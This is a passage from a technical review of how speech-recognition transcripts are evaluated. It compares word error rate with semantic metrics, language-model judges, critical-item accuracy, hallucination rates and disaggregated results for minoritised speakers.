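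| you're a bully | you're bullied | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| you're a bully | your your bullet | 1 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| to callier center | to calgary center | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| to callier center | to cali or centers | 1 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The transcript "You're bullied" turns the person who bullies into the victim, but it gets a BERTScore of 0.94. "Your your bullet" is nonsense and gets 0.84. BERTScore matches each word to the closest one available, so even poor transcripts usually score fairly high, and readers unaware of this might think 0.84 is a good result. Some evaluators rescale the score so that unrelated text scores near zero, which means BERTScores from two papers may not be comparable.

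SeMaScore separates "bullied" from "bullet" much better. But it gives the harmless "20 percent" almost the same score as "you're bullied", probably because "20" and "twenty" share no characters, so the segment counts as completely wrong. WER also penalises "20", but a normaliser that converts numbers would have prevented that.

These few, very short examples show that the failures happen, but not how often. However, short utterances are common in voice commands and among people who speak in two- or three-word phrases.

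### Language-model judges

A more recent approach is to show a large language model both transcripts and ask whether they mean the same. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, instruct the model to concentrate on names and the speaker's main intent, and to ignore fillers, other disfluencies and punctuation. Their sentence-level semantic error rate (S²ER) is the share of utterances that fail:

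S²ER = utterances judged not equivalent / all utterances

A model's answer can depend on which of two texts it reads first. Jiang and colleagues therefore ask twice whether the texts are equivalent, reversing the order the second time, and accept the pair only if both answers are yes. They do this three times and take the majority result.

In one of their examples, "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" came out as "Let's open the window?". Three of the seven words are missing, so the WER is 42.9%, but S²ER counts no error. In another, "Try Qwen3-ASR to get the transcript!" came out as "Try Kunthreesir to get the transcript!". The WER is only 16.7%, but the utterance fails because the software's name is lost.

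S²ER counts an utterance with one serious error the same as one that is complete gibberish, and a long utterance has more chances to fail than a short one. On one English test set, the same transcripts had a WER of 11.9% and an S²ER of 21.5%, so the two scales aren't comparable. The instruction to ignore disfluencies also favours transcripts of what the speaker intended to say, which would make the measure useless to a therapist who needs the repetitions.

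Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, try to find the individual errors that matter. Their program aligns the two transcripts and cuts them into matching segments, usually a word or a few words long. For each segment that differs, a language model works through a rubric, which is a fixed set of questions:

1. Do the two pieces of text belong together, and is there enough evidence to judge them?
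2. How does the meaning differ?
3. Could a reader still recover the intended meaning from the context?

For the last question the model also gets the ten utterances before and after. Fixed rules then convert its answers into a label, consequential or inconsequential, and the semantic impact error rate (SIER) counts only the errors in consequential segments:

SIER = word errors in consequential segments / words in the reference

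One TED speaker said "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story" (12 words). One service dropped "not", for a WER of 8.3% and an SIER of 8.3%. Another kept "not" but added "uh, well" at the start, for a WER of 16.7% and an SIER of zero. The first transcript has the lower WER even though it reverses the speaker's point.

SIER can also change the ranking of whole systems. One commercial service from Qwen had a lower overall error rate than one from Doubao (9.6% against 11.1%) but a slightly higher rate of consequential errors (3.6% against 3.4%). The second gap is too small to mean much, because the SMART judge makes mistakes. Gu and colleagues had five people label each of 600 differing segments as consequential or not. SMART flagged 83% of the consequential segments, and 86% of the segments it flagged were consequential.

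The other measures did worse on the same segments. The same language model without the rubric found 73% of the errors that change the meaning, and 76% of its flags were right. BERTScore and SeMaScore each found 91%, but only 21% of BERTScore's flags and 26% of SeMaScore's were right, even though Gu and colleagues chose the thresholds that suited them best. BERTScore's 21% is no better than flagging every segment would achieve. A judge modelled on S²ER found 96%, and 30% of its flags were right. The comparison is a little unfair to BERTScore and S²ER, which were designed for whole utterances.

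A third kind of judge sorts transcripts by severity, much as a human assessor would. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues had language models label French transcripts "identical", "useful", "bad" or "incomprehensible". The number of transcripts under each label would be easier to understand than an average similarity of 0.91. But they had no human labels, so they could only compare the results with SemDist, whose scores for "useful" and "bad" transcripts overlapped heavily. That boundary matters most here because it separates harmless errors from errors that change the meaning.

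### Checking the measures against people

Any of these scores is better than WER only if it matches human judgement more closely. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues built HATS-en, the largest openly available test of this in English, for *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026), using recordings of people reading audiobooks. They ran the recordings through four recognisers and made 1,000 comparisons, each with the reference and two different system transcripts. The 119 participants had to choose the transcript that better kept the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand, without hearing the audio or being able to declare a tie.

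The judges were unanimous on 48.1% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Sharma and colleagues kept only the unanimous comparisons and counted how often each metric gave the better score to the transcript the judges chose.

WER matched them least often, at 75.5%, while CER matched them 86.3% of the time. The best version of BERTScore beat WER but not CER. The best version of SemDist beat CER, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend CER as the default, with a semantic metric as a second check. The results slightly weaken the case for semantic metrics, since CER, a calculation from the 1980s or earlier, did about as well as a language model with billions of parameters.

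Newer methods had a clearer advantage in the earlier French version of the test. When the judges were unanimous, CER agreed with them 77% of the time. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues got 90% agreement from SemDist with the best language model, and 94% by asking GPT-4.1 which of two transcripts was better. When they included the comparisons on which people had disagreed, GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 79%, although some of those comparisons may have no right answer.

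The results depend heavily on the language model used. In French, SemDist matched human judgments between 59% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how its word embeddings were combined into a sentence embedding. The worst version did worse than WER. Very small language models did no better than chance at choosing between transcripts. Readers therefore can't interpret a SemDist score unless the evaluator names the model and settings. Both studies also picked their best versions using the same comparisons they report, so those versions would probably do a bit worse on new data.

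HATS-en is also an indirect test of whether a metric detects meaning-changing errors. The judges weighed fluency as well as meaning, so they could prefer a fluent transcript that changed the meaning to a clumsy one that preserved it. They chose the better of two transcripts, which doesn't establish that the better one is acceptable. The speech is carefully read audiobook text, which contains little of the dialect, stuttering or hesitation that causes recognition errors for minoritised speakers.

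Jiang and colleagues checked S²ER more directly. They asked 25 ordinary people and 5 experts whether transcripts of 120 utterances in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two kept the meaning. The language model's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.83 to 0.90, slightly better than the experts' answers did. This is good evidence for S²ER in widely written languages, but with only 40 utterances of each type, rare kinds of error could easily be missing from the test.

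*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a collection of African speech recordings, reports the broadest attempt to use a language model as a judge for languages with little written text. The team fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3n model on recordings of people describing pictures in 19 languages. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19,903 of its transcripts for how much of the meaning they kept. The average score was 0.667 when the judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, and 0.744 when it could give any value from 0 to 1.

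The scores sometimes rank transcripts in the opposite order to WER. In Akan, a transcript with a WER of 7% scored 0.5 because a plural pronoun had become singular, while one with a WER of 37% scored 1 because Gemini classified all the differences as harmless.

Native speakers of Akan and Amharic scored 99 of the transcripts on the same scale from 0 to 1. Their scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.74 for Akan and 0.68 for Amharic, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.14 on average. This agreement is fairly good, but Gemini's score for a single transcript could still be quite wrong. One Amharic transcript got 0.5 from Gemini, with the explanation that it used "minor, valid synonyms and spelling variations", although the rubric classed spelling variations as harmless.

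Nobody checked the language model's judgements in the other 17 languages, which include Dagbani and Ikposo. These two lack even a ready-made version of MMS, Meta's speech recogniser for more than a thousand languages. The language model was probably trained on far less Ikposo than Amharic, so the check in Amharic is weak evidence that its judgements in Ikposo are reliable. Ikposo had the lowest meaning score of the 19, and without a native speaker it is impossible to know how much of that is due to the recogniser's errors and how much to the language model's.

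### Habitual "be"

In African American English, "she be working" means that she usually or regularly works, not that she is at work at the moment. Linguists call this form habitual "be". A recogniser that writes "she is working" gets one word wrong and turns a statement about her routine into a statement about right now. If a caller to a benefits office says "he be at the house" and the transcript has "he is at the house", an official could draw the wrong conclusion about who lives there.

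Speech recognisers have trouble with habitual "be". Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, ran DeepSpeech and Google's cloud service on more than 100 hours of African American speech. They compared habitual "be" with other uses of "be", controlling for factors such as noise and the amount of speech around the word. The systems were more likely to misrecognise both habitual "be" and the words around it. The two systems are long out of date, so the size of the effect today is unknown. Later tests on sentences like "she happy", where speakers leave out "is", suggest that grammar still causes errors.

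In the example, "She is working" has one error in three words, a WER of 33%. "She usually works" has two errors, a WER of 67%, although it is much closer to what the speaker meant.

Embedding scores would probably miss the change too, because the two sentences share their subject and main verb and differ only in a short grammatical word. BERTScore barely changed when "you're a bully" became "you're bullied", which is a larger change in wording and at least as large a change in meaning.

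The training data are another problem. Habitual "be" looks the same as other uses of "be", such as the one in "she will be working", so a model has to tell them apart from context. In *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English* (2022), Santiago, Martin and colleagues trained classifiers to do this in transcripts, but the F1 score was only 0.65 even after they balanced the training examples. Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024) improved on this kind of classifier by using knowledge of the dialect's grammar, but note that examples of habitual "be" are rare. They add that language researchers who do consider the structure of African American English often remove or neutralise the differences. A metric that treats "be" and "is" as interchangeable would also neutralise the difference between them.

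A current large language model, by contrast, was almost certainly trained on descriptions of habitual "be" and could explain it if asked. It is less clear whether the model uses that knowledge when it scores thousands of transcripts, partly because of its instructions. The French severity labels count slight changes in syntax as harmless if the sentence remains understandable, and the WAXAL rubric counts dialectal variation as harmless. Both rules are sensible in general, but a judge that applied them to "she is working" could easily dismiss the change as a dialect form put into standard English.

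Semantic metrics could plausibly either catch or miss recognition errors involving habitual "be", but no published test seems to settle the question. The studies by Martin and Tang, Santiago and colleagues, and Previlon and colleagues show that recognisers and text classifiers struggle with habitual "be", but none of them scored the resulting errors with SemDist, BERTScore, SeMaScore or a language-model judge. HATS-en, the French comparisons and the tests of S²ER and SMART were not designed to include African American English.

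Researchers could use a simple test to check whether a metric detects errors that change the meaning. They would take sentences with habitual "be" from transcripts that keep the speakers' grammar and make two altered versions of each. One would replace "be" with "is", and the other would make an equally small change that doesn't affect the meaning, such as "going to" for "gonna". Speakers of African American English would confirm which changes matter. A useful metric should score the first version worse nearly every time, and researchers could report the share of pairs where it does. The same design would work for other features, such as a tone in Yoruba or a pronoun in Akan.

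### When WER and meaning scores agree

Alsayegh and Masood (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* that semantic metrics mostly repeat what WER already shows. In September 2025, they tested eight commercial services on 732 utterances from eight people with dysarthria. Across all transcripts, the correlation between WER and BERTScore was −0.95, so transcripts with more wrong words almost always had lower meaning scores. Of the 1,857 transcripts with a WER of at least 50%, only 23 (1.2%) had a BERTScore of at least 70 out of 100.

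This conclusion is reasonable for averages. WER and BERTScore give the same answer about whether a service works better for mild than for severe dysarthria, and WER takes less compute. But the correlation is between two automatic scores, and nobody asked listeners whether the transcripts kept the meaning. If BERTScore gives "you're bullied" a score of 0.94, then agreement with BERTScore does not prove that WER tracks meaning.

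The range of transcript quality also affects the correlation. Pooling nearly perfect transcripts with complete failures produces a strong correlation, because almost any measure can tell those apart. For mild dysarthria, where 87% of transcripts had no errors, the correlation was only −0.62. Alsayegh and Masood attribute the weaker correlation to the narrow range of scores and not to real disagreement between the metrics, which is probably right. But people are also most likely to trust the text without checking it when the dysarthria is mild.

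The 23 exceptions they found are all transcripts with a high WER that kept their meaning. They also didn't look for the more dangerous cases, where the WER is low but the meaning is reversed, for example by a missing "not".

WAXAL appears to support the same argument. Diack and colleagues report that languages with a lower WER, such as Wolaytta and Shona, also got the highest meaning scores. Shona fits this pattern well, but Wolaytta's WER of 43.4% is exactly the average for the 19 languages.

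| Language | WER | Meaning score (0, 0.5 or 1) | Rank by WER | Rank by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 22.8% | 0.713 | 1 | 7 |
| Shona | 33.8% | 0.784 | 4 | 2 |
| Akan | 35.3% | 0.611 | 5 | 14 |
| Wolaytta | 43.4% | 0.804 | 12 | 1 |
| Fulani | 56.3% | 0.760 | 17 | 4 |
| Ikposo | 80.7% | 0.511 | 19 | 19 |

Across all 19 languages, the rank correlation between a low WER and a high meaning score is only about 0.33. Some of the mismatch could come from the data, because the two scores use different training and test splits for 13 of the languages. The correlation is no stronger for the six languages with matching splits, though six is very few. Differences in word length could also explain part of the mismatch, since one wrong suffix makes a long Fulani word count as an error. So could differences in Gemini's proficiency in each language. These figures don't show that WER is a good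 substitute for a meaning score when comparing languages.

WER and meaning scores can also improve by different amounts. Jiang and colleagues simulated users who correct a transcript by speaking to the system. After one correction, S²ER on an English test set fell from 21.5% to 12.4%, while WER fell only from 11.9% to 11.0%. The design partly explains this gap, because the simulation stops once the judge accepts a transcript and counts that utterance as a success from then on, so S²ER can never rise. But the gap is also what we would expect if users correct the words they care about and leave the rest.

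Even a near-perfect correlation would leave room for serious mistakes in single utterances. Suppose a clinic's service transcribes 1,000 instructions of seven words each and drops "not" from ten of them. That adds 10/7,000, or 0.14 percentage points, to the WER. Two services could differ by that much for harmless reasons, so a buyer comparing them could easily miss the problem. S²ER would rise by one percentage point if the judge caught all ten errors, which is easier to notice but could still be overlooked in an average.

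A person has to read some of the transcripts to find such errors. It makes sense to start with those that have a low but non-zero WER, because high-WER transcripts are obviously bad and most readers will distrust them. A language-model judge can shorten the list by flagging likely problems, as long as speakers of the dialect or language also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed. SMART, for example, missed about one consequential segment in six, and reading such a sample is the only way to find out what a judge like this misses.

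## Counting errors in names, commands and invented text

A wrong surname or street can disappear into an average as easily as a missing "not". If evaluators know beforehand which parts of a transcript must be right, they can score those parts alone:

Critical-item accuracy = critical items transcribed correctly / critical items spoken

Names make up so little of most speech that errors in them hardly affect WER. In Mansoor and colleagues' dictation test, 183 of the 10,776 words were names. Deepgram's service got 81.4% of the names right and 91.1% of the other words. That was the widest gap in the test, but it added only about 0.2 percentage points to Deepgram's WER.

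In all the studies below, researchers or a company wrote the list of critical items. Harrington and colleagues expect names, places, medical conditions and drug names to come up often in healthcare and policing. These are a sensible start, but they leave out words like "not". The transcript that reversed the patient's statement about the blue tablets would score perfectly against a list of drug names. Speakers would also add items that an outsider wouldn't think of. For the Aboriginal people who put on a "white voice" to get a phone to call a relative, the relatives' names belong near the top of the list.

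### Street names in San Francisco

Taxi companies and some emergency call centres already use speech recognition on phone calls, where the street name can matter more than everything else the caller says. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to record "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco boulevard names. They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. They counted a name as right if the transcript's spelling sounded the same, such as "Caesar Chavez" for "Cesar Chavez", and drew up the accepted spellings by reading through the transcripts.

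On average, the models got 44% of the street names wrong, according to the latest version of the paper. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives 39% without explaining the difference. Both figures depend on which models the team included, and five of the 15 were sizes of Whisper, down to a tiny one. The largest Whisper got 27% of the names wrong, although its overall WER was 14%. The easy words "I'm on" lower the WER. A recogniser that always got them right and always got a one-word street name wrong would have a WER of 33% and a critical-item accuracy of zero.

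Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people with a different primary language. The 46% figure probably covers only the ten participants who didn't list English. A further 49 listed English and another language, and if all 59 had averaged 46%, the overall error rate would be about 50%. The gap appeared in all four companies' models, but its exact size is uncertain with so few people.

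Telling the models to expect an address made almost no difference. Listing all 29 names in the prompt raised the average accuracy of the models that accept prompts to 76%, so they still got about one name in four wrong.

One wrong street may be around the corner from the right one and another may be across the city. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured a downstream loss, which is the average practical cost of the errors:

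Downstream loss = total cost of errors in a practical unit / number of requests

They looked up the streets in Whisper-Base's transcripts on Google Maps and measured the driving distance from each one to the street the speaker had named. The average was 1.26 miles for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for speakers with a different primary language.

They left out 212 recordings (9%) for which Google Maps found no location, and six that led more than 20 miles away. They meant this to be lenient, since a dispatcher would notice such failures. But a transcript too garbled to match any street then drops out of the average, so a worse recogniser could in principle get a lower loss. Evaluators should report the share of requests with no usable location alongside the distance.

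Zhou and colleagues also estimate that these errors would cause 43,500 hours of delay a year in San Francisco. This estimate is much less reliable, because they multiply a five-minute delay by 2,000 phone bookings every weekday and assume that dispatchers use a small model and that almost nobody catches a wrong address before the taxi leaves.

Publishing the list of critical items lets developers train on it. When the team trained Whisper-Base on fewer than 1,000 synthetic clips of the same San Francisco streets, accuracy for speakers with a different primary language more than doubled. When they trained it on other street names, overall accuracy only rose from about 40% to 46%. A taxi company can reasonably train on every street in its city, but a benchmark meant to represent names in general needs some that developers haven't seen.

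### African names

For *AfriNames*, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 African names from a large database, textbooks, baby-name websites, interviews and social media. They inserted names from the list into English sentences, which African speakers read aloud. In one example, Amazon's service transcribed a sentence about a man called Ifeadigo and his wife Chiamaka as beginning "if you did good", and wrote "she america" for Chiamaka. The table gives the WER on test sentences with no detected names and on sentences with a name from the list.

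| System | Sentences without names | Sentences with African names |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 18.7% | 41.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 27.3% | 50.9% |
| Amazon | 27.9% | 55.6% |
| Google | 46.4% | 70.0% |
| Whisper medium, retrained by the team | 17.2% | 10.8% |

The retrained model did better on sentences with African names than on sentences without any, possibly because it had learnt sentence templates as well as names. Olatunji and colleagues had built 28,000 sentences by filling 140 templates with different names. When they scored only the names, the retrained model's character error rate was 70.4%, against 85.5% for Whisper large. Both figures are probably too high, because the team used software to find the names in each transcript, and if it didn't recognise a garbled name as a name, every letter counted as missing.

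More recent systems do not seem to have solved the problem. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 recognisers on 3,121 recordings of African names, averaging about two and a half seconds each. The 17 recognisers from other developers had error rates between 60% and 85%, though many of them have a WER of around 2% on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection. The two best, at 24.2% and 12.4%, were products of Intron Health, the company that ran the test. Intron trains its recognisers on African English, so a lead is plausible, but the test was not independent. Some of the errors may be harmless alternative spellings.

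Results look very different on a benchmark with other names. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tested 17 recognisers on 300 English recordings about office work, and all of them got at least 89% of the personal and team names right. Evaluators who report "accuracy on names" therefore need to say whose names they tested.

### Getting every item right

The company besimple.ai designed VoiceCodeBench for software that acts on what it hears, such as a phone agent that ships an order to the address a caller gives. One wrong item can spoil the whole request, so the main score counts complete successes:

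All-items-correct rate = recordings with every critical item right / all recordings

Each recording contains about five critical items, such as dates, email addresses and product codes. A language model checks whether the correct value can be recovered from the transcript. For example, a phone number without spaces passes, but a web address with a missing separator fails. The model's decisions matched a human reviewer's in all 200 cases sampled.

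| System | Words correct (100% − WER) | Critical items correct | Recordings with every item right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | 94.5% | 87.0% | 53.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 94.5% | 77.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT Live Transcribe | 94.1% | 91.4% | 67.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 90.5% | 88.0% | 59.3% |

Voxtral and AssemblyAI got the same share of words right, but Voxtral succeeded on far more recordings. Deepgram had the lowest word accuracy in the table but nearly matched GPT-4o Transcribe on complete successes.

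The all-items-correct rate also depends on how many items each recording contains. If a system gets each item right 95% of the time, independently, it gets every item right in 77% of five-item recordings and 60% of ten-item recordings. Rates from two tests are comparable only if the recordings contain similar numbers of items.

### Commands

A voice assistant can misspell half a request and still do the right thing. The intent error rate counts only the requests it misunderstands:

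Intent error rate = commands for which the assistant picks the wrong action / all commands

In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a study at Apple, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured this with 91 people who stutter. Each person recorded 121 commands in their own words. A speech-language pathologist had graded their stuttering as mild (up to 5% of words disfluent), moderate (6–20%) or severe (more than 20%). The team ran the recordings through Apple's recogniser from about 2022, then passed the output to the software that works out what a user wants.

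| Severity | People | Average WER | Average intent error rate | People with a WER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 84.0% |
| Moderate | 44 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Severe | 22 | 49.2% | 18.4% | 27.3% |

For people with severe stuttering, the recogniser made about one error for every two words, but the assistant misunderstood fewer than one command in five. Most of the analysed errors were extra words, often from repeated syllables, which the software that interprets commands can often ignore. So WER can overstate failure for a particular task. The intent error rate, the share of commands misunderstood, would understate failure in dictation, where the extra words end up in the message.

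The last column of the table is based on a WER of 10% as a possible minimum standard for a useful voice assistant, a threshold Lea and colleagues borrowed from earlier work on speech disabilities. Six of the 22 people with severe stuttering had a WER below 10%, which shows how much individuals vary within a group. But the threshold seems too strict for commands, because the assistant would fail the standard for the other 16 people even though it understood most of the group's commands.

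The intent error rate can also make an assistant look better than it is. Apple's team tested the recogniser separately from the software that decides when a speaker has finished. That software cut off 23.8% of the recordings from the 41 people recruited later, all of whom had moderate or severe stuttering. A command that is cut off will often fail even with a good recogniser, so the real failure rate was probably higher than the rate in the table. An assistant can also choose the right action but get the details wrong. In one of the paper's examples, "add apples to my grocery list" becomes "had had balls to my grocery list". Whether that counts as an intent error depends on whether the definition of the action includes the item to buy.

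Apple's team then adjusted the recogniser and removed repeated words from its output. For the people recruited later, WER fell from 25.4% to 9.9% and the intent error rate from 10.4% to 5.4%. Both measures showed improvement, although WER made the system look much worse than the intent error rate did.

### Rules for sorting dictation errors

Instead of choosing critical items beforehand, evaluators can sort every error by type. Mansoor and colleagues wrote a rule for each type, and a program applies the rules to the comparison between reference and system transcript. They tested eleven systems this way. These are some of the rules:

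| Error type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Name error | A word of a name is missing from the transcript |
| Missing stretch | Five or more words in a row are missing |
| Cut-off ending | The last three or more words are missing |
| Failed clip | The clip's WER is at least 50% |
| Wrong writing system | Most letters belong to a different script from the chosen language's |
| Missing language | Less than 20% of the words in one language's part of a two-language recording come through |
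| Invented text | The transcript has text for a clip without speech, or a short stock phrase in place of everything the speaker said |

Some of these errors are invisible to someone who reads only the transcript. A message without its last sentence, for example, can look complete. On whispered English, Zoom and one of AssemblyAI's models had similar error rates (34.7% and 30.5%), but AssemblyAI's model cut off the ending of four of the 16 clips and Zoom cut off none. Sixteen clips are too few to be sure of the difference.

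The rules also caught failures that matter to bilingual speakers. When the team selected only English in the settings, three of the systems (Gemini, Deepgram and the team's own installation of Whisper) dropped the speech in the other language in 86–99% of the recordings that combined English with another language, compared with 33–46% when the team selected both. With the English setting, Whisper translated the other language into English in 18% of the recordings, so the reader would see fluent text and no gap. The recordings were artificial, each joining clips from two different people, so the rates for natural conversation could be quite different.

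This approach is easy to repeat, and anyone who disagrees with a threshold can change it and rerun the program. It would also be easy to add a rule for stuttering, since speech recognisers sometimes turn a repeated syllable into extra words, as when "vocabulary" became "vocab cab Cavaleri" in Apple's study.

The rules don't measure how serious an error is, though, so a missing "not" counts as one missing word. The English results come mainly from one member of the research team reading 106 messages, and the researchers' company makes dictation software. For minoritised speakers, the rules are therefore more useful than the scores.

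### Invented text

The remaining failures are sentences that nobody said. They need two rates:

Hallucination rate = clips with invented text / clips checked

Harmful hallucination rate = clips with harmful invented text / clips checked

Allison Koenecke and colleagues made the problem of invented text widely known with a 2024 study of Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcripts in that study contained invented content, that roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful, and that recordings with long pauses had more inventions. About 0.38% of clips, or one in 260, therefore produced potentially harmful invented text. The 2024 study sorted the harmful cases into invented violence, false associations (such as a made-up relationship or illness) and false authority (such as thanking viewers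 as if presenting a video).

A hallucination rate means little without the length of the recordings. If a recogniser invents text in 1% of 30-second clips, independently, a 15-minute medical appointment has a 26% chance of containing at least one invention. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented text in four of 16 conversations, a much higher rate than 1%, but these were whole conversations and not short clips. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much".

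Later versions of Whisper still invent text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 invented text for 40.3% of the sounds it was given that contained no speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that the modified Whisper of that name produced no harmful inventions on the recordings identified in the 2024 study, although it repeated itself in a loop on ten of them. This is encouraging, but a model can do well on recordings where an earlier one failed and still invent text on others.

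The newest results vary between versions of Whisper. Mansoor and colleagues tested several on ten clips of silence or background noise. OpenAI's older Whisper-1 service produced text for all ten, mostly "you" or "Thank you for watching." The team's own copy of Whisper produced a stray full stop or "so" for six. OpenAI's newer streaming service produced no text.

Developers often prevent such output by using a speech detector to discard silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. With a detector called Silero, the team's copy of Whisper produced no text on the ten clips, but its WER on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4% because Silero discarded much of the whispering. Another detector, TEN, let through enough noise for Whisper to produce text on two clips, but the WER on whispered speech was only 10.7%. Nobody in this test had dysarthria, but the condition can make a voice very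 weak, so a setting that removes hallucinations could also remove some of these speakers' words. Evaluators should measure hallucinations and lost words on the same people.

Ashungafac and colleagues also tested models on silence, but their percentages reach 212% for one model, so they cannot be shares of clips. Ordinary WER is undefined for a recording without speech, because the reference has no words to divide by. The number of clips for which each model produced any text would have been easier to interpret.

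### How many clips a test needs

If a recogniser invents text in a share p of clips, the chance that a test of n clips shows no invented text at all is:

Chance of seeing none = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so more than a third of such tests would find no cases. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, with the number of clips needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

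| True rate | Chance that 100 clips show none | Clips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.38% (harmful inventions in the 2024 study) | 68% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The number of clips needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error is roughly 3 divided by the true error rate. By the same rule, an evaluator who finds no invented text in 300 clips can say that the true rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. OpenAI's streaming service passed all ten silent clips, but a system that fails on 26% of such clips would also pass all ten about one time in twenty.

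One case of invented text is also not enough to estimate a rate or compare systems. One case in 100 clips is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%. An evaluator needs about 2,300 clips per system to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate. These numbers assume that clips are independent. Someone who pauses a lot will produce many clips that are likely to trigger invented text, so 300 clips from three people provide much less information than 300 clips from 300 people. The number of clips needed is a serious obstacle for small communities, which may not have thousands of recordings.

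Evaluators can learn more from a small test by choosing risky recordings, such as those with long pauses, as long as they then weight the results by how common each type of recording is in actual use. For example, if clips with long pauses make up 10% of a service's recordings, and a check finds invented text in 5% of those and 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%. Without this weighting, the test is still good for comparing systems, but it is a poor guide to how often users will encounter invented text.

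### Finding the inventions

No automatic method finds invented text reliably. The 2025 tests with non-speech audio produced a list of Whisper's most common inventions, which software can search for and delete. This catches "Thank you for watching", but it could also delete a real thank-you, and no such list would include the sentence about the dead wife. CrisperWhisper's developers delete words timed by the model at less than 50 milliseconds. This removed the repetition loops, but an invented sentence with normal timing would remain.

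A program can use a reference transcript to flag clips with many extra words, but extra words are not always inventions. In the dictation test, ElevenLabs' output had 5.7% extra words even when compared with the record of what the reader had said. That record leaves out fillers, so some of the extra words may be real "um"s. The program can also miss inventions that replace speech instead of adding to it. On two short Spanish clips, Whisper replaced everything the speaker said with a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias", which a word-by-word comparison counts mostly as wrong and missing words.

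So a person has to listen to the clips. In the aphasia audit, nearly all the confirmed inventions were in clips of speakers with aphasia, which lasted 39 seconds on average. Playing 787 of these clips once takes eight and a half hours, and playing 2,300 takes 25 hours. The listener then has to decide whether each suspicious phrase is an invention or a bad mishearing, and whether it is harmful. At least two people should judge some of the clips independently, because the rates depend on these decisions.

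Testing before release will miss the rarest cases of invented text, however carefully people listen. If an AI scribe that writes up medical appointments invents something harmful in one visit out of a thousand, a test of 300 visits has a 74% chance of finding nothing, but a million visits will contain about a thousand cases. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, want these scribes to be audited the way medical devices are monitored after they go on sale, and want patients and clinicians to help decide what the scribes should do.

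## Comparing groups of speakers

Like WER, a count of wrong names or invented sentences can mislead if it combines all speakers. Suppose 90% of the words in a test come from group A, for whom a recogniser has an error rate of 5%, and 10% come from group B, for whom the rate is 30%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5%, which hides the much higher rate for group B.

| | Old version | New version |
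|---|---|---|
| Group A (90% of words) | 5% | 4% |
| Group B (10% of words) | 30% | 35% |
| All words | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Gap (B − A) | 25 points | 31 points |
| Ratio (B / A) | 6.0 | 8.8 |

The average error rate fell even though the recogniser got worse for the people it already served badly. With these shares, a one-point drop in A's error rate offsets a nine-point rise in B's.

Real test sets can be more lopsided. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that English in 15 European accents makes up only 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches. If the error rate on those 29 hours rose by 30 percentage points, the overall error rate would rise by about half a point.

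The remedy is to report results separately for each group of speakers, which is called disaggregated evaluation. Other fields do this routinely. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results by race, gender and age.

### The 2020 audit of five commercial systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of study in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black speakers and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC, Rochester in New York State and Princeville, a small rural town in North Carolina. The white speakers came from two places in California.

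Age and gender also affect error rates, so the team used propensity-score matching. A statistical model estimated how likely each clip was to come from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The team then paired clips from the two groups with nearly equal estimates. This left 2,141 clips from each group, 19.8 hours in all.

| Recordings | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
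|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips, average of five systems | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| All clips, Microsoft (lowest error rate) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| All clips, Apple (highest error rate) | 45% | 23% | 22 points | 2.0 |
| Identical phrases, average of five systems | 19.4% | 9.6% | 9.8 points | 2.0 |

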